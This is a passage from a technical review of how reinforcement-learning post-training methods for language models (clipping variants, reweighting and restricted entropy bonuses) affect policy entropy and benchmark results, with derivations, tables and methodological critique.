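where $V$ is the expected reward and $\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)$ is the entropy summed over the whole response. The proposition assumes independent logits. If the policy is certain of every token, its entropy is zero and so is its gradient.

The gradient can be small whether training has succeeded or failed. Suppose a policy writes one token and puts 99% on one option and 1% on another. The entropy is 0.056 nats, so the gradient can't exceed 0.11. It is actually 0.014, whether the 99% option is right or wrong. The second part of Shen's proposition bounds the lost reward by the gradient's size divided by a quantity proportional to the probability of the most likely optimal response. If the policy gives almost no probability to any optimal response, the bound allows a large loss even when the gradient is tiny.

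The bound on the gradient is very loose for long responses. A 1,000-token response averaging 0.018 nats per token has an entropy of 18 nats, which gives a bound of 36. But with rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient in Shen's setting couldn't exceed about 11 anyway. The proposition explains why learning stops when entire responses are nearly certain, but it can't predict when a real run will slow down.

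### Collapse caused by rounding

Training software can cause some of the entropy loss. Petrenko and colleagues found that common software rounds a model's outputs to bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit number format, before computing the importance ratio. They prove that this makes the ratio too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper clipping limit too early, which holds back rare tokens that should gain probability. Punished tokens reach the lower limit too late, so training can suppress them further. The effect resembles a clip with more room below 1 than above it, and it lowers entropy.

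Rounding the log-probabilities should, by itself, cause only a tiny average error. For a token with a probability of 1%, the error would be roughly 0.01% of the ratio, while the clipping limits are 20% away from 1. Petrenko and colleagues provide stronger evidence by measuring the clipping itself. They found that rounding made tokens hit the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. Computing the ratio in full precision removes the problem. They report that numerical fixes alone brought their model to 79% on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate apps, which they call a state-of-the-art result. Two runs with the same written settings can therefore differ in entropy because their software rounds numbers differently.

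### When low entropy matters

Low entropy does no harm where only one continuation is sensible, such as the result of a multiplication. Putting more probability on a good solution also helps a user who asks for a single answer, and much of the early gain from reward training may come from this. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its accuracy on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench rose as entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.89.

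Entropy collapse narrows the range of problems that the model can solve with many attempts. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of updates per batch from one to four, average accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but pass@64 fell by 3.1. On MATH500, pass@64 fell from 96.8% to 90.8%, or 30 problems out of 500. Average pass@64 was still higher than before training, but only because of gains on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each. On the other three benchmarks, the collapsed model solved fewer problems in 64 attempts than the original model. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, pass@64 fell from 80.5% before training to 70.4%.

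Entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on every mathematics benchmark (0.13 to 0.59), while its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42. On IF-Eval, entropy correlated positively with average accuracy (0.63) and negatively with pass@64 (−0.32). Entropy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a drop in entropy has done damage. Cheng and colleagues had already shown that a policy trained with their method can end with lower entropy than one trained with plain GRPO and have equal or better pass@k.

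The timing of a collapse also matters. Petrenko and colleagues found that checkpoints with more entropy over their whole training history tended to have higher test accuracy, while entropy differences confined to the final steps mattered little. Runs that collapsed early did much worse on AppWorld. The comparison mixes different algorithms, so entropy may not be the only cause, but the result fits the way policy gradients learn. An early collapse removes alternatives before they have been tested. By late in training, most of the alternatives that a collapse removes are no longer needed, though the model may need that variety again if it goes on to train on new tasks.

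## Asymmetric clipping and when it makes entropy blow up

Entropy collapse does the most damage early in training, so many practitioners try to slow the loss of entropy from the start by raising the upper limit in the clipping rule. This lets the reward increase the probabilities of rare tokens further before clipping stops it. Unlike an entropy bonus, the change does not add a reward for randomness.

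### Why the usual limits hold back rare tokens

With the usual margin of 0.2, the incentive to raise a rewarded token's probability ends when its importance ratio reaches 1.2. Because this limit is proportional, it is much tighter in absolute terms for rare tokens. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. For a token at 90% the limit would be 108%, so it never applies, and the same is true for any token above about 83%.

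Suppose a policy starts its solutions with a useful but unusual step 1% of the time, and every batch raises that step's probability as far as the clipping limit allows. The probability then takes 22 batches to reach 50% with an upper limit of 1.2, and 16 batches with an upper limit of 1.28. Real training will usually be slower, because a batch can reinforce the step only if a successful rollout contains it.

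Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the looser upper limit, known as clip-higher, in *DAPO*, an open-source training system for reasoning models. They replaced the single margin with two, so that the clip becomes

$$\operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}),$$

with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$ as the standard values. As Park and colleagues recount, Yu and colleagues found that raising $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ reduced entropy collapse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, adds that DAPO beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME with half the training steps, while plain GRPO scored far lower and collapsed. But DAPO changed other parts of the training too, so its overall score doesn't measure the effect of the clip.

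*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* compares the clips more directly. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@32 on AIME 2024 for the 7B model. OPEFO, the paper's own method, needs no clip.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Pass@32 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 updates per batch | 45.5% | 44.8% | 59.8% |
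| The same with clip-higher | 49.8% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 50.1% | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus, $\lambda=0.01$ | 47.8% | 48.0% | 50.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 51.9% | 62.4% |

On the 7B model, plain GRPO's entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. Clip-higher partly prevented this, although entropy oscillated. With the entropy bonus, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps.

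Clip-higher raised accuracy by 4.3 points on both models, more than the 0.7 and 1.3 points in Cui and colleagues' tests. It didn't improve pass@32 on AIME, so the extra entropy did not clearly widen the range of problems the model could solve. Small differences in these results are less reliable because the team chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the test benchmarks. The pass@k figures also contain an error or a lot of noise, because the entropy bonus scores 46.9% at $k=8$ but 43.9% at $k=16$, and more attempts can't lower the true pass@k.

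### What each clip does to entropy

The terms "clip-high" and "clip-higher" are easy to confuse. Park and colleagues call the upper clip "clip-high" and show that it lowers entropy. DAPO's "clip-higher" raises the upper limit, so the clip acts less often and entropy rises. The lower clip raises entropy, so loosening it speeds up entropy collapse, as Jin and colleagues found when they reduced the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72.

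There are four cases, depending on the sign of the advantage and the direction in which the ratio has moved.

| Advantage | Ratio | GRPO's rule | Effect of the clip on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above the upper limit | Stops raising the token | Lowers it |
| Negative | Below the lower limit | Stops lowering the token | Raises it |
| Positive | Below the lower limit | Keeps raising the token | No clip |
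| Negative | Above the upper limit | Keeps lowering the token | No clip |

Park and colleagues derive these effects by treating the clip as an extra update. The derivative of the clipped objective with respect to the ratio $r$ is

$$A+\max(-A,0)\,\mathbb{1}[r<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}]-\max(A,0)\,\mathbb{1}[r>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}].$$

The first term is the ordinary update. If a rewarded token has passed the upper limit, the last term equals $-A$ and cancels the first. The upper clip therefore has the same effect on entropy as punishing that token, which lowers entropy if the token is rare, by the covariance rule for entropy collapse. The lower clip cancels a punishment, so it has the same effect as a reward, which raises entropy if the token is rare.

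For natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, the result is

$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\propto\mathbb{E}[A\,s_v]+p_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(-A,0)\,s_v\mid\text{low}]-p_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)\,s_v\mid\text{high}],$$

where $s_v=-\log\pi_v-\mathcal{H}$ is the token's surprisal minus the entropy, and $p_{\text{low}}$ and $p_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a token lies beyond the lower and upper limits. The signs in the table hold if the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, which makes $s_v$ positive.

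This is usually true of a language model because one token has most of the probability at most positions. A token at 99% can't become 20% more likely, so the tokens that reach the limits are nearly always rare. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top token had at least 99% of the probability at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps.

The proof applies only when the top token has a very high probability, at least about 98.7% for a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens. This covers most positions but excludes forking tokens, where the policy has real alternatives. The clip can have the opposite effect at those positions. For example, if a rewarded token's probability rises from 60% past 72%, the upper clip keeps entropy up by preventing the distribution from narrowing further.

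The proof also assumes independent logits and a single update from one sampled token. To check the result in a real network, Park and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B one ordinary update, copied the complete training state, and changed only the clipping in the next update. Turning on the upper clip lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and turning on the lower clip raised it by 0.0005 to 0.0006. Each clip moved entropy in the same direction whether or not the other was on. This is good evidence that clipping caused the entropy changes over a single step.

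### Training on random rewards

With real rewards, learning also lowers entropy, which makes the clip's effect hard to isolate. Park and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards, unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Such rewards favour common and rare tokens equally on average, so to first order they leave entropy unchanged, and any systematic change has to come from the clips.

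Entropy still fell with the standard margins of 0.2. Removing the upper limit while keeping the lower one made entropy rise. Tightening the lower limit also raised entropy, as the formula predicts, and the pattern persisted with a KL penalty. Under random rewards, entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo models. Part of the collapse under GRPO is therefore a side effect of clipping and would happen even if the model had nothing to learn.

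One likely reason the upper clip has a larger effect than the lower clip under symmetric margins is that equal margins on the probability ratio are unequal in log-probability. An upper limit of 1.2 allows the log-probability to rise by 0.18, while a lower limit of 0.8 allows it to fall by 0.22. Equal pushes up and down move a rare token's log-probability by about the same amount, so upward pushes reach their limit sooner. An upper limit of 1.25 would make the two log-probability margins equal, and DAPO's 1.28 is slightly above that.

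In a randomly initialised model, by contrast, entropy stayed roughly constant under random rewards. The model's distribution was almost uniform, so every token was about as surprising as the average and the clips had no consistent effect. By the same reasoning, restoring the usual limits after an entropy explosion would do little to lower entropy, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

Clipping also affects what the model can solve. The table shows Park and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three training runs.

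| Limits on the ratio | Average accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| 1.2 only | 35.6% | 50.2% |
| 0.8 only | 38.2% | 58.5% |

Removing the upper limit raised pass@32 by 5 points without reducing average accuracy, a better result than clip-higher's on AIME in the OPEFO comparison. But it also made training less predictable, with a standard deviation in MATH500 accuracy of 11 points, compared with 2 under the standard limits. Across three runs, an 11-point deviation means the best and worst were about 20 points apart.

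### How one successful rollout can flatten the distribution

A looser upper clip can also cause entropy to explode without any bonus, as it did when Qu and colleagues trained on problems that the model almost never solved. They explain it as follows:

1. A correct rollout for a very hard problem contains steps that are improbable under the current policy. A high upper limit allows a large update towards those steps.
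2. One or a few gradient steps can't move most of the probability onto the new solution. They take some away from the tokens the policy used to favour, and no new favourite replaces them.
3. Some tokens in the successful rollout gain much more than others. These are often words such as "Wait" and "maybe", which tend to come before uncertain positions.
4. The flatter distribution makes later rollouts more random, and repeated updates of this kind compound the effect.

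A choice between two tokens shows why entropy rises when learning is only partly complete. Suppose the policy gives 98% probability to its usual token and 2% to the token from the correct rollout. Its entropy is 0.10 nats. If clipping limits the probability ratio to 1.2, the new token can rise to 2.4% and entropy to 0.11. If the limit is 6, the new token can rise to 12% and entropy to 0.37. Entropy peaks at 0.69 when the two tokens are equally likely, then returns to 0.10 once the new token reaches 98%.

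A rise in entropy is therefore a normal stage in learning something new, and it should reverse if the policy keeps getting rewarded for the same step. Such repeated rewards would be rare on Qu and colleagues' problems. At the original model's success rate, only about one in 22 groups of eight rollouts contains a correct one, and the next correct rollout may take a different route. The policy could then shift some probability towards many solutions without learning any of them. This extension fits their account, but they did not track individual tokens to test either part of it.

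Failed rollouts can add to the effect. Qu and colleagues note that those sampled from an older version of the policy tend to raise entropy. This makes sense if most of the punished tokens are ones the policy favours.

Qu and colleagues may have used a far looser upper limit than DAPO's. They list clip values of 0 and 5.0 in their training settings but don't state whether these are margins or limits. If they are margins, the upper limit is 6, and training stops pushing down a failed rollout's token once its probability has fallen at all. Both settings would then raise entropy. If they are limits, the upper one is 5 and there is effectively no lower clip. In either case, a token at 1% could rise to at least 5% on one batch, compared with 1.28% under clip-higher. Qu and colleagues don't specify the limit for the run that exploded.

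### Delayed collapse or explosion?

Verma, whose book supplied the earlier argument that no constant bonus can hold entropy steady, reached the opposite conclusion. He was training a search agent, a model that looks up information over several turns before answering. In his first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. After two runs with a bonus failed, he tried clip-higher (chapter 42). Entropy fell more slowly but still collapsed. Verma warns that a short test can end before the collapse, which makes it easy to mistake the delay for a cure.

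He also argues that clip-higher can't make entropy explode because it loosens a constraint and doesn't reward the policy for being random, but Park and colleagues' random-reward run shows that this argument can't be right in general. After they removed the upper limit, the remaining lower clip was enough to raise entropy without a bonus. Clip-higher still has a real advantage over a bonus, because it only lets the policy learn more from tokens that appeared in successful rollouts, whereas a bonus raises the probability of all the tail tokens at every position.

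Verma doesn't report the upper limit or entropy values for the clip-higher run, so this account is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The next run combined an upper margin of 0.28 with Clip-Cov, and entropy stayed in a band that drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64.

These are the main results for looser upper clips without a bonus:

| Experiment | Upper limit | Task | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
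| Park and colleagues, real rewards | None | Mathematics | Fell, but less than with a limit |
| Park and colleagues, random rewards | None | Nothing to learn | Rose |
| OPEFO comparison | 1.28 | Mathematics | Partly avoided collapse, with oscillations |
| Verma | Not given | Search over several turns | Collapsed later |
| Qu and colleagues | Not given | Nearly unsolvable mathematics | Exploded |

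A looser limit allows larger increases, but the other forces in training determine which way entropy moves overall. Park and colleagues removed the limit completely, and entropy still fell when the rewards were real.

The clip has no effect while every ratio is 1, so it can only change entropy if training reuses old rollouts. Qu and colleagues trained asynchronously, generating new rollouts while the trainer was still updating the model, so some ratios could be far from 1 before the first update on a batch. In Jin and colleagues' tests, reuse sped up the fall in entropy under the standard limits and the rise in entropy under a looser one, so reuse doesn't determine the direction either.

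Task difficulty is the most plausible cause of the different outcomes. On ordinary problems, the model's common tokens are usually right, so rewarding them lowers entropy by more than a looser clip raises it. Random rewards remove this effect. Nearly unsolvable problems weaken it, because few groups contain a success and those successes reinforce unusual tokens. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' finding that the covariance between probability and advantage is smaller on hard prompts. If this explanation is right, the entropy of Verma's agent collapsed because the agent succeeded often enough to reinforce its usual behavior, while Qu and colleagues' model succeeded too rarely to keep its entropy from exploding.

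This explanation is untested, because the experiments also differ in model, task and software. A test would train the same model separately on ordinary problems and on nearly unsolvable ones, using upper clipping limits of 1.28 and 6 on each and keeping the number of updates per batch fixed. If difficulty matters most, the higher limit should make entropy blow up only on the nearly unsolvable problems.

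### Limits that depend on the token and the stage of training

A single upper limit applies to all rewarded tokens, although only the rare ones need a higher limit. A limit of 1.28 lets a token's probability rise from 1% to 1.28%, but it also lets another's rise from 70% to almost 90%, which lowers entropy.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the margin shrink as the token's probability grows. In the linear version, the margin is $\alpha\pi_\theta+\beta$ with a negative $\alpha$. The new probability $\pi_\theta$ appears on both sides of the resulting condition, and solving for it gives

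$$\pi_\theta\le\frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi_{\text{old}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability at the time of sampling. With $\alpha=-0.3$ and $\beta=0.4$, chosen here for illustration, a token at 1% can rise to 1.4%, while one at 70% can rise only to 81%.

They apply the same idea to the lower limit. The probabilities of rare tokens in failed rollouts can then fall further than usual, and those of common tokens less far. In training, entropy rose steadily with the adjusted upper limit and fell steadily with the adjusted lower limit, so the two limits give the trainer separate controls for raising and lowering entropy.

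They then combined the controls in three schedules:

- **Increase, then decrease.** The upper limit starts loose for rare tokens and returns to normal by the halfway point. The lower limit then gradually loosens for rare tokens.
- **Decrease, increase, decrease.** Training starts with normal limits and lets entropy fall. The upper limit gradually loosens for rare tokens during the first half and stays loose, and the lower limit follows in the second half.
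- **Oscillating decay.** The trainer switches to the entropy-raising limits when entropy drops to 20% of its starting value, and to the entropy-lowering limits when it exceeds a ceiling. The ceiling falls steadily from the starting value to the 20% floor.

Chen and colleagues report that these schedules reduced collapse and improved benchmark results. Only the third responds to measured entropy, while the other two follow the step count. The decrease-increase-decrease schedule, for example, would keep loosening the upper limit until the halfway point even if entropy were already exploding.

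### Clipping all four cases

GRPO does not clip the ratio when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1. The gradient is proportional to the ratio, so if a token's probability has risen to five times its old value, a failed rollout pushes it down five times as hard. This can happen when a token appears in both good and bad solutions, because updates from the good ones can raise its probability before a bad one pushes it down.

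Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that these oversized punishments remove useful reasoning steps and collapse entropy. Their method, ABC-GRPO, clips the ratio on both sides before multiplying it by the advantage, whatever the advantage's sign. They also have to drop the minimum in GRPO's objective, because it would always select the unclipped value in the case they want to limit.

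The experiments tested the method on Qwen3 base models, with all four margins set to 0.2 and clipping as the only difference from the baselines. The decision to evaluate the final checkpoint was made in advance, which is fairer than choosing a checkpoint by its test scores. The results are for the 1.7B model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
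| Before training | 10.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 17.5% | 49.7% |
| DAPO's clip-higher | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| ABC-GRPO | 20.7% | 55.3% |

ABC-GRPO kept entropy substantially higher than GRPO did. Its advantage over clip-higher is less certain. The two tied on pass@64 here, and ABC-GRPO led by 1.8 points in average accuracy on the 4B model. Liu and Chen describe the two methods as competitive.

The additional clip also prevents a failed rollout from directly lowering a noise token's probability once that probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling. This lasts for the remaining updates on that batch. The next batch resets the ratio to 1 and restores the correction, so the risk is greatest when a trainer reuses each batch many times. Liu and Chen's argument is about entropy collapse, and the experiments don't show how the method behaves when entropy is already rising.

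### Balancing entropy without a clip

None of these clips can help a trainer that makes only one update per batch of fresh rollouts. In the On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO) paper's experiments, entropy collapsed as quickly with one update per batch as with eight, although accuracy was higher with one. OPEFO therefore reweights updates instead of clipping them.

It first estimates how much the update for each sampled token will change the entropy:

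$$\Delta\mathcal{H}_t\approx-\eta A_t(1-\pi_t)^2(\log\pi_t+\mathcal{H}_t),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the sampled token's probability and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $S^+$ be the total of the predicted increases in a batch and $S^-$ the total size of the predicted decreases. OPEFO multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+w$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-w$, with

$$w=\frac{S^--S^+}{S^-+S^+}.$$

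This makes the predicted increases and decreases equal. For example, if $S^-$ is 10 and $S^+$ is 9, $w$ is about 0.053 and both totals become 9.47. If the increases are larger, $w$ is negative and the method reduces entropy, so in principle it counters inflation as well as collapse.

The same estimates support Park and colleagues' account of clipping. In a run with clip-higher, most tokens beyond the upper limit were predicted to raise entropy, and most tokens beyond the lower limit were predicted to reduce it.

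The estimate is rough. In the earlier example with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, it predicts that rewarding one sample of the rarest token raises entropy by 1.22 nats, while Luo and colleagues' formula gives a rise of 0.32. For the most common token, it predicts a fall of 0.04, while their formula gives a fall of 0.14. Balancing these estimates therefore doesn't guarantee constant entropy, although OPEFO's entropy curve was the smoothest in the comparison.

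The correction was also very small. Over training, $w$ averaged 0.001, which means the predicted decreases were only about 0.2% larger than the predicted increases. With $w$ fixed at 0.001, the 7B model's average accuracy was 49.8%, slightly below the 50.1% for single-update GRPO without balancing. Recomputing $w$ for every batch gave 52.4%, so its changes during training seem to matter more than its average size.

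## Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Clipping and reweighting control entropy by changing how training responds to rewards. Another approach keeps an entropy bonus but limits it to tokens that are already plausible under the model. The trainer rescales these tokens' probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the entropy from them alone, so probability that moves into the tail of unlikely tokens adds nothing to the bonus.

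### AEnt's clamped entropy

Shen's method, AEnt, replaces the ordinary entropy with a "clamped" entropy, which the trainer computes at each position in three steps:

1. Rank the tokens by probability and keep the top share, $1-p$. Call this set $K$.
2. Renormalise the probabilities within the set: $\tilde\pi_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_{u\in K}e^{z_u}$.
3. Take the entropy of the result: $\tilde{\mathcal{H}}=-\sum_{v\in K}\tilde\pi_v\log\tilde\pi_v$.

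Suppose three sensible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and 150,000 tail tokens share the other 5% evenly. If the clamp keeps only the sensible tokens, their probabilities become 63.2%, 26.3% and 10.5%, with an entropy of 0.88 nats. The table shows how the entropy changes if the sensible tokens lose another 5 percentage points to the tail, in proportion to their probabilities, or if the first token loses 5 percentage points to the second.

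| Distribution | All tokens | Top three tokens | Top 67% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.63 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| 5 more points in the tail | 2.31 | 0.88 | 1.87 |
| 5 points from first token to second | 1.67 | 0.92 | 1.43 |

The ordinary bonus rewards the leak about 18 times as much as the shift between sensible tokens. When the set is limited to the top three tokens, the bonus rewards only the shift.

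The last column is closer to what Shen did with language models, where $p$ was 0.25 or 0.33. If $p$ is a share of the number of tokens, as the definition's wording suggests, $p=0.33$ keeps about 100,000 of the 151,643 tokens in a Qwen vocabulary. The leak in the table would then still receive about 70% of the ordinary bonus. In a real model, the clamp would probably remove even less of the bonus, because the least likely third of the vocabulary has almost no probability. Shen's synthetic test used a much stricter clamp, with $p$ between 0.98 and 0.997, which kept 300 to 2,000 of the 100,000 actions.

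Even with a strict clamp, the tail gains some probability. The bonus lowers the logit of the 60% token and raises the other two, and after the softmax, some of the probability lost by the 60% token goes to tokens outside the set. If every logit could move independently, the tail would initially grow a little over a quarter as fast as under an ordinary bonus with the same coefficient. The growth would stop once the three sensible tokens were equally likely, because the clamped entropy would then be at its maximum.

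### AEnt's results

Shen compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus on three models: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH; a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained on 40,000 problems from OpenR1-Math; and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 6,000 problems from DeepMath. The table gives the unweighted mean score on six mathematics benchmarks.

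| Model | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

AEnt had the best average score in all three settings, beating the ordinary bonus by 1.6 to 2.7 points. In the first setting, it reached GRPO's best score in 35 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 57. After about 175 steps in that setting, GRPO had lost most of its entropy and the ordinary bonus made entropy fluctuate sharply, while AEnt kept entropy stable.

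The individual differences are small. With four attempts per question, AEnt's lead over GRPO on AIME 2024 in the first setting is three correct answers out of 120. Shen also chose each method's checkpoint by its average test score, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

AEnt also adjusts the bonus coefficient during training, so the clamp may not account for all of the gain. When Shen held the coefficient constant, the test scores were similar, so the adjustment doesn't seem to explain the gain. But with a constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply midway through training, and the model wrote longer responses that repeated the same reasoning. The clamp didn't prevent inflation by itself, which is unsurprising if it kept at least two thirds of the vocabulary.

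### Smaller sets

TRE (Huang, Lu and colleagues) uses a much smaller set. One version keeps only the two most likely tokens. The other keeps a nucleus, the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities sum to at least 99%. If a single token has 99% of the probability, the nucleus contains only that token, its entropy is zero, and the bonus switches off at that position.

A small set also limits how large the entropy can be, so they multiply it by $\log|\mathcal{V}|/\log|K|$, where $|K|$ is the number of tokens in the set. For two tokens and a Qwen vocabulary, the factor is about 17. An even split between two tokens then receives the same bonus as a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary would under the ordinary bonus. In PAEC, Yang, Liu and colleagues also normalise the entropy of a nucleus, because a position would otherwise look more uncertain just for having more candidates.

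Huang, Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and report that TRE consistently beat PPO both with and without an ordinary entropy bonus on MATH, Countdown and a task that trains a model to be helpful and harmless. This supports excluding the tail more directly than AEnt's results do, because TRE's token sets are much smaller. However, a two-token set can also exclude good alternatives. If three sensible tokens have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, the bonus doesn't encourage the third.

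### How Lp-Reg protects rare tokens

Huang, Xu and colleagues designed low-probability regularization (Lp-Reg) to stop training from eliminating rare but useful words such as "wait", but the method doesn't reward entropy.

At each position, the trainer sets a threshold for presumed noise, using a rule called min-p:

$$\tau=\kappa\max_u\pi_\theta(u).$$

With $\kappa=0.02$, the rule discards every token whose probability is at most 2% of the top token's. The trainer then renormalises the rest to make a proxy distribution:

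$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\sum_{u:\,\pi_\theta(u)>\tau}\pi_\theta(u)}&\text{if }\pi_\theta(v)>\tau,\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Finally, the trainer adds a penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, with a coefficient of 1. It applies only at positions where the sampled token meets three conditions:

- **It is rare.** Its probability is among the lowest 1% of all sampled tokens in the batch, or the lowest 0.5% for the 32B model.
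- **It isn't presumed noise.** Its probability is above $\tau$.
- **It has a negative advantage.** The ordinary update would therefore make the token even rarer.

Suppose the policy assigns probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10% to three common tokens, 2% to "wait", and the remaining 3% to the tail. The threshold is 1.2%, so the proxy keeps "wait" and raises its probability to about 2.06%. In one response that Huang, Xu and colleagues examined, the cut-off for a rare token was 2.6%, so "wait" would qualify if the rollout had a negative advantage.

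They use the forward KL divergence, which grows without limit if the policy's probability for any token in the proxy approaches zero. The policy can otherwise differ from the proxy with little penalty. This suits a proxy that is only a filtered version of the model's own distribution and isn't necessarily a better policy.

With one update per batch, though, the penalty is too weak to cancel the punishment directly. The trainer builds the proxy from the current policy in these runs, so the penalty pushes a token's logit by $\pi_{\text{proxy}}-\pi_\theta$, or about +0.0006 for "wait". With an advantage of −1, the ordinary update pushes the same logit by −0.98. The penalty has a larger effect on the tail, since it moves some of the 3% there to the kept tokens. Lp-Reg may therefore help partly by suppressing noise, though its purpose is to protect rare words. This calculation treats the logits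 as independent, so it ignores indirect effects through shared parameters. With several updates per batch, the proxy comes from the policy that generated the rollouts, so the penalty grows stronger as the probability of "wait" falls.

### Lp-Reg's results and the long run

Huang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for about 1,000 steps and Qwen2.5-32B-Base for about 800, both on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The 80/20 method updates the policy only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

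| Method | 14B, 1 update per batch | 14B, 8 updates | 32B, 1 update per batch | 32B, 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 51.1% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Clip-higher | – | 56.2% | – | 51.5% |
| KL-Cov | – | 57.3% | – | 50.0% |
| 80/20 | 57.5% | 55.9% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 57.1% | 52.5% | 50.6% |

Lp-Reg's best result, 60.17% on the 14B model, is 2.66 points above that of the next best method. Lp-Reg led on both models with one update per batch. With eight updates, KL-Cov narrowly beat it on the 14B model, and both clip-higher and 80/20 beat it on the 32B model. Each figure is the best score from the whole run, so the table doesn't show how well each method performed at the end of training.

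In a separate run, the 32B model was trained with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps (81,204 GPU-hours) and remained stable. Huang, Xu and colleagues say that other methods of entropy control collapse in this regime. But their comparison runs on this model lasted only about 800 steps, so there is no equally long baseline to measure the benefit against.

With Lp-Reg, the 14B model's entropy fell at first, rose gradually as accuracy improved, and then levelled off. Clip-higher made entropy rise continuously.

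They then changed one part of the method at a time, using the 14B model with one update per batch:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Regularise the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy instead | No improvement; entropy spiked, then collapsed |
| Remove the noise filter | Entropy exploded and accuracy collapsed |
| Fix the threshold at 2% | Worse than min-p, but better than GRPO |
| Apply the penalty to successful rollouts too | Better than GRPO, but slower to learn |
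| Reverse the KL divergence | Much worse |
| Vary $\kappa$ from 0.01 to 0.03 | Little difference |
| Protect the rarest 0.5% or 1.5% of tokens | Little difference |

Two of these results are hard to interpret. If removing the filter were the only change, the proxy would equal the current policy and the penalty would be zero. Training would then reduce to single-update GRPO, which scored 57.4% at its best checkpoint and did not collapse this way. The test is also described as keeping tokens below the threshold out of the gradient update. If so, training on failed rollouts couldn't directly lower the probability of noise tokens, and that could have caused the explosion.

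The reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}})$, is infinite whenever the proxy assigns zero probability to a token that the policy could sample. The software must have had some way of handling those zeros, which may have contributed to the poor result as much as the direction of the divergence did.

### Does probability separate useful tokens from noise?

All of these methods assume that useful rare tokens are more probable than noise. Huang, Xu and colleagues support this by showing that exploratory words have a higher average probability than irrelevant ones, but they acknowledge that a threshold can't separate the two perfectly. For example, half of the exploratory words could have a probability of 0.5% and half 5.5%, for an average of 3%, while all the irrelevant words have 1%. A threshold of 1.2% would then remove all the irrelevant words, but also half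 of the exploratory ones.

Their measurement covered only the 64 most likely tokens at each position, so it may understate the difference. Most irrelevant tokens probably rank far below those 64. A threshold should therefore easily remove the extreme tail, but tokens near the threshold are difficult cases.

For example, in one annotated response, the filter kept rare uses of "Then" and "Wait" but discarded "We", "also" and "that", which Huang, Xu and colleagues describe as relatively irrelevant. The discarded words are ordinary in mathematical writing, and an unlikely "also" needn't damage a solution. A low probability can just mean that another wording is slightly more likely.

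They also found that the share of rare tokens above the threshold fell during training, and took this as a sign that noise increasingly dominated the lowest probabilities. This reasoning is partly circular, because the threshold defines which tokens count as noise. The share could also have fallen because the policy became more confident and pushed reasonable alternatives below the threshold.

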